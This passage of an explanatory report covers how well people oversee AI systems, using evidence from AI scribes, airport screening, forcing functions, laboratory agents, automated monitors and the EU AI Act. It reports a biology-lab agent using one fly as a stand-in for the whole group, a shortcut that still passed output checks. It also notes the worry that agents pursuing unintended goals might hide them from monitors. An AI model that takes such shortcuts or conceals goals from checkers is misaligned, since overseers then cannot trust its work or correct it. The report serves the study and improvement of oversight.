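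People leave many errors unreported even without AI, as the Australian aircraft engineers did when they corrected colleagues' work. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* found that only 30.8% of 1,551 Chinese operating-room nurses who had seen a near miss in the past year had formally reported one. In *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital*, 22% of staff said they would consistently document an error that someone caught before it reached the patient. So if people don't report an agent's mistakes, that alone doesn't show that AI has changed their habits.

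An experiment could test the two predictions by giving people identical work with planted errors and telling them, at random, that it came from a human colleague or an AI. Participants would have a simple form for reporting problems, and the researchers would count both the errors they fixed and the errors they reported.

### How often AI errors reach medical records of incidents

The best evidence that people correct AI errors without reporting them comes from UCSF, where doctors could comment on an AI scribe's draft inside the app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 50,123 consultations and found written comments on 467, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 doctors had left any, and one doctor had written 151. Seventy-two comments were about medication errors, such as wrong doses.

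Dai and colleagues caution that doctors may correct errors without reporting them, so few comments may not mean few errors. If the scribe had made errors in one note in ten, as the scribe in the British pilot did, doctors would have commented on fewer than a tenth of the faulty notes. This is only a rough estimate because the British practices used a different product. Asking doctors directly may not help much. In a 2024 pilot at another organisation, doctors rated only 356 of 7,545 notes despite having a survey designed for the purpose, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

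Even fewer AI errors seem to reach databases that cover many hospitals. Pennsylvania's database received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) searched it for incidents involving AI and found very few reports that described AI as a cause. Most reports in the sample described AI preventing or detecting a problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In one of the exceptions, a new AI program sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to find an urgent one.

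The Patient Safety Authority thinks the true number may be higher. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it, and a doctor who follows bad advice may not discover the mistake until much later. The agency now asks staff to write "AI" in their reports and name the software. If they do, the count will rise even if nothing else changes.

American regulators have a separate database for medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

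The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gives the event's location, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. The database classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. These categories suit a broken pump better than an AI system that works as designed but becomes less accurate when a hospital's patients change. The database recorded two deaths, but the reports indicated that the device did not cause either one.

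According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, manufacturers must report serious problems, but doctors and patients don't have to. The standard device codes don't identify AI, so researchers have to search for AI devices by hand. Regulatory databases can show that a particular failure has occurred, but not how often AI systems fail or whether doctors have become less willing to report failures.

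Researchers who study clinical AI could more often record its errors and whether doctors follow its advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that three of 11 studies reported errors or malfunctions in the AI. None reported how often doctors accepted or overrode its advice.

### Incident reviews in software teams

Software firms often review outages to work out what went wrong, and many promise not to blame individuals. There appear to be no published figures on how often these reviews find that an agent's mistake was a cause, or on whether teams report fewer problems after they adopt agents. The 290 reports of agents mishandling files, mentioned earlier, came from users who chose to report them, so they can't show how many other users kept quiet.

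Unreported mistakes can be easier to trace in programming than in medicine, because a team's code history can preserve both the agent's faulty line and the reviewer's correction. Researchers could collect these corrections and check how many led to a report or a change in the agent's instructions. They would miss mistakes that someone fixed before the code entered the history, and the records don't always show which changes came from an agent.

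### AI personas in small teams

An AI could also affect reporting by changing how safe people feel with their human colleagues. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into teams of three for a ten-minute text chat. Some teams had only human members, while others included one or two AI agents with human-sounding names. Each agent had either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and sought agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and disagreed. The researchers did not tell participants that any teammate might be an AI.

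Teams ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. Participants then rated their team's psychological safety, using statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Psychological safety was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in teams with two people and one contrarian AI than in all-human teams. Supportive AIs had no detectable effect on psychological safety, although they improved the quality of discussion.

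Participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones. They identified AI teammates as AI in 31% of cases, but also thought human teammates were AI in 28%. A disagreeable agent can therefore make a team feel less safe without anyone recognising it as a machine. Such an agent may also be useful, because on the survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved their answers more than people in all-human teams.

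The experiment gives only weak evidence about speaking up at work. It measured how participants felt, not whether they reported errors, and the participants were anonymous strangers with no manager to fear and no reason to meet again. Employees usually know which colleagues are AI systems, and may take criticism from them less personally. The experiment also had no human contrarian for comparison, so the effect may come from disagreement in general. Still, an employer who wants an agent to challenge employees' reasoning should check whether employees become less willing to admit mistakes in front of it.

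### Reporting before and after AI

No published study appears to have measured whether people report a smaller share of the errors they find after an AI joins their team. The closest is *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system*, from Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan. It compared 18,767 eye operations before the hospital introduced an AI safety check with 18,762 afterwards. The AI was checking people's work rather than having its work checked by them. The earlier figures came from staff reports and surgical records, while the later ones also drew on the AI's logs, so the number of recorded incidents could rise even if staff reported fewer.

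A better study would start before the AI arrived. Researchers could plant errors in drafts by human colleagues, then plant similar ones in the AI's drafts after it joined the team. In both periods, they would count how many errors people found, how many they fixed and how many they reported. They would also need to follow a team that never got the AI, because a new manager or a simpler reporting form could also change people's habits.

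## Ways to keep overseers alert, skilled and responsible

Planting known errors in an AI's work shows how many an overseer catches, and may also help the overseer catch more. Airports have used this method for both purposes for years.

### Planted errors

Many airports use software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught each fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few fakes must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

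The fakes counteract the low-prevalence effect by making targets more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In the fourth, they found 68.7% of the rare letters normally and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one.

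The benefit was narrow. In another of the experiments, students got no better at finding a letter the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. So planting errors seems to teach people what to look for more than it makes them search harder. A finance team that keeps finding planted typing errors might get no better at noticing that an invoice is missing.

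Planted displays also made up a quarter of all displays in the last experiment, which doubled the share that contained a target from 20% to 40%. An employer who plants one error in every hundred documents should expect a smaller effect. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the software detected more threats than screeners at airports without it, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

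Planted errors don't work well if overseers can tell they were planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the doctored images from their airport. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes among loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes in bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of fakes overall, but if they caught every unconvincing one because it looked wrong, they caught only about 82% of the convincing ones.

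An employer can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the AI system has made. Before the work goes out, someone must also remove any planted errors the overseer missed. Individual scores will be rough. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. Pooling the results of twenty such overseers would narrow the range to about 55% to 65%.

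Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use these scores for workplace surveillance. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing anonymous results with the whole team. This would make people less afraid of the test, and the pooled figure is also more reliable.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. It might make them commit to their own answer first, or wait to see the AI's. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals, identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave the right advice three times out of four. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

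| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it probably led people to reject some correct advice too. That could still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

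Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

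According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who got them accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who got the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. One follow-up analysis linked the questions about assumptions to lower accuracy than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer shouldn't choose between such features by asking users which they prefer.

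*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Doctors who answered before seeing an AI's diagnosis also did no better than those who saw it first.

Forcing adds time to every task, including the many where the AI is right. It may also become less effective with use. Sessions averaged 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues', too short to show whether people start answering the questions by habit, as many do with permission prompts.

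Making checks easier may work better than demanding more thought. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 participants in total, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reviewer who can click on a figure to see the invoice it came from has less reason to trust the figure blindly.

### Taking the work back for a while

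An employer can also periodically return an automated task to people. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), with participants doing several tasks at once in a flight simulation. Participants detected few failures of the automated engine monitoring during their first 40 minutes with it. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had used it throughout.

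This is easy to do in a control room, where the operator can take over for ten minutes and then hand back control. When the AI is better at the work, though, manual periods add errors. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of invoices wrong and a person gets 5% wrong. If people process one invoice in 20 by hand, the error rate before any checking rises from 1% to 1.2%. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how often an employer should repeat the manual period over a year.

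Manual periods like this are meant to restore attention, while scheduled practice without AI is meant to preserve skill and needn't involve live work. A radiologist could read old scans without AI every month and then compare their readings with the correct diagnoses. This would avoid any risk to patients and show whether the radiologist's ability was declining.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly work unaided, but the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from comparing airline pilots by how recently they had practiced flying. A trial could assign overseers at random to practice or not, and later count how many of an AI's errors each group caught. It should also compare practice at doing the work with practice at finding errors in finished work, because an overseer who will never have to take over may need only practice at finding errors.

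Practice is easy to cut when staff are busy, because nobody notices the loss until the AI fails. An employer who is serious about it has to count practice hours as part of the job.

### Limits on pace and time

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or change tasks. The limit seems to come from general vigilance research rather than studies of X-ray screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested the limit for four months at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to the usual sessions or to sessions of up to an hour, and analysed results from 41 screeners who inspected more than 436,000 images.

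When the workload was low or average, screeners in the longer sessions kept catching about as many planted threats as time passed. Under a high workload, they sped up and caught fewer. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. Among screeners inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of planted threats caught fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, while at a slower pace it stayed stable.

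Neither pattern proves that a fast pace caused the misses, because nobody assigned the pace at random. The screeners in the longer sessions could also stop early if tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. But in a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners who worked for an hour without a break did not get worse, although they reported more distress than those who took breaks.

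For people who oversee AI, limiting how many items they review per hour may therefore matter more than limiting how long each session lasts. Halving the pace would double the number of reviewers needed. The airport results may also make long sessions look better than they would be for AI overseers, because the screeners regularly saw planted threats and got feedback on them. Someone who approves an agent's memos for an hour may find nothing wrong in any of them.

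Rotation can also mean giving the work to a different person. Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, naming an "AI skeptic" each week and occasionally bringing in outside experts, because familiarity makes reviewers complacent. These are suggestions rather than test results. Familiarity is also useful, since a reviewer from another department may not know that a particular supplier has never charged for delivery before.

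### Auditing, monitoring and steering agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh found that even an attentive overseer often cannot see an agent's errors, although most of these remedies assume otherwise. They observed a computational biology team testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept. They describe three practices: auditing an agent's finished work, monitoring the agent while it runs and steering it with instructions beforehand.

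In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's answers fell within the team's tolerance and would have passed a check of the output. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists found the error when they examined how the agent had worked.

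Auditing the method revealed the shortcut, but such audits can take a long time. In an example from Passi and Singh, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The laboratory might have caught the fly error with less work by testing the agent on data in which no single fly resembled the average, because the shortcut would then have given a wrong answer.

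Another task was to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. Ryo checked the results with a graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. Some mistakes were obvious on the graph, but an error of a single video frame could be hard to see. One of the programming languages involved counts from zero and the other from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame, even though the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

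This example shows what someone monitoring an agent would need to look for, but not how well people spot it under time pressure, because the team was not watching agents live. Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few such cues instead of a complete record of the agent's actions.

It was also hard to decide how much instruction to give an agent. If the scientists gave it only the goal and the data, it had to guess much of the method and did slightly worse in one small test. If they spelled out the steps, they did much of the thinking themselves, and the agent cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Instructions also prevent only mistakes someone has anticipated, and few people would think to tell an agent not to use one fly to stand in for the rest.

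These examples come from one laboratory and can't show how often each practice fails. The output alone would have satisfied the team, which is more worrying because the team was there to evaluate agents and so had more reason to examine their methods than a scientist who just wanted the answer.

### A named owner for each agent

Giving every agent a named human owner makes it harder for people to treat its errors as someone else's responsibility. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that reviewers are more likely to stay engaged if they feel the AI is helping them with work that is still theirs. The experiments on accountability give this idea only mixed support.

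Passi and Singh think appointing a responsible person is not enough. An organisation should also decide who can stop the agent, revoke its passwords, inspect its records, make it redo work and challenge a result before anyone relies on it. Without those powers and the time to use them, that person may only be there to take the blame.

Ownership can also conflict with another of Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations, that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve. A sales manager who owns an agent knows it well but wants it to bring in sales, which gives them a reason to overlook its exaggerations. The manager could own the agent and answer for it while a colleague with no sales target approves its riskier messages. This takes a second person's time, which is easier to justify for a few risky messages than for everything the agent sends.

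### Automated checks in place of routine approval

An employer can also have software approve routine actions instead of people. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked it nearly every time. Software also doesn't get tired, and it can check far more work than people can read.

Some AI companies already depend on automated monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of its agents' activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

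Automated reviewers can also find subtler errors than a dangerous command. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Using several systems clearly helps, although it would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers might be most useful if they looked for missing information.

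The main objection is Bainbridge's, that people are left with rarer and harder cases and less practice. Whether errors really become rarer depends on which cases people see. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and an automated check flags nine of the ten along with 2% of the harmless ones:

| What the person reviews | Requests | Dangerous ones | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
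| Everything, with no automated check | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Only what the check flags | about 29 | 9 | about 31% |
| Only what the check passes | about 971 | 1 | about 0.1% |

A person who reviews only the requests that a check flags will find dangerous ones often enough to stay alert, and will have few enough requests to read each one properly. But they never see the dangerous requests that the check misses, and searching for those among everything it passes is nearly hopeless. It would make more sense to review a small random sample of the passed requests, with planted errors mixed in, and to improve the check whenever someone finds a mistake.

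The cases left for people are also harder to judge. Users seem to give plans more thought than permission prompts, but an agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. The fruit-fly agent had a reasonable goal and produced an acceptable answer, but it was wrong to skip a step along the way. Pistillo and colleagues add that once agents also set research priorities, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

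Automated checks also need oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that having several models check one another reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and that someone still has to establish whether the AI's judgement is correct. If the agent and the checker are versions of the same model, they may share a blind spot. Pistillo and colleagues also worry that agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend might learn to hide this from whatever is checking them.

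Despite these objections, the case for automation is strong for routine actions whose danger software can recognise, because human reviewers catch so little. It is weaker where a mistake can't be undone or where the right answer depends on something the software can't know, such as what a customer agreed to by phone.

### How strong the evidence is

Few of these remedies have been tested on professionals doing their normal jobs. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence that they help overseers catch more errors, strongest first.

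| Remedy | Professionals at work | Laboratories, simulators and staged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Airports with them detected more threats, but the comparison was not random | Gains in all four of Becker and colleagues' experiments, mainly for the kinds of target planted |
| Limits on pace | Catch rates fell at a fast pace in two airport studies, but nobody assigned pace at random | Breaks made no difference to performance in an hour-long simulation |
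| Automated checks for routine actions | – | A large advantage over hired professional testers, in the vendor's own study |
| Periodic manual control | – | A clear gain in one flight simulation |
| Cognitive forcing | – | A gain in 2021, but weak or no effects in later experiments |
| A named owner | – | Only indirect and mixed evidence, from experiments on accountability |
| Unaided practice | – | Only indirect evidence, from pilots' recent flying |

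Automated checks had the largest effect, but they rank third because the evidence comes from one company with a product to promote and shows only that software can replace a poor human check, not that the remaining human checks get better. Unaided practice ranks last for lack of tests, although it may be the only remedy here that preserves the ability to take over from an AI.

An employer could combine several of these measures cheaply. Planted errors would show whether a slower pace or a change of reviewer made any difference, and the employer could find out that a remedy wasn't working before spending much on it.

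### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

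The law also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, because a regulator could ask for evidence of how many errors overseers catch.

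The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Employers should check the Act's current text to see which date applies to them.

### Green's objection to requiring oversight

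Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring this oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The promise of oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both would go through public review before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

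Passi and Singh share much of this criticism but think people remain necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. They think developers and employers should have to give overseers the information, time and authority to do the job. Abolishing the oversight requirement might also leave a rejected loan applicant with nobody who could reverse the decision. An overseer who catches only 30% of a system's errors is still better than none if the organisation would use the system anyway.

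Suppose human staff get 5% of decisions wrong, and an agency replaces them with a system that gets 10% wrong and an overseer who catches 30% of its errors. The overseer reduces the error rate to 7%, which is better than the system alone but worse than the original staff. If the agency would not have bought the system without the promise of oversight, that promise has led to more errors. If the system gets only 4% wrong, the same overseer reduces the rate to 2.8%, and Green's objection is much weaker.

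An agency could find out which situation it is in before it commits. It could give the system and its overseers a set of past cases with known answers, allow them only the time they would have in practice, and compare their error rate with that of the staff they would replace.
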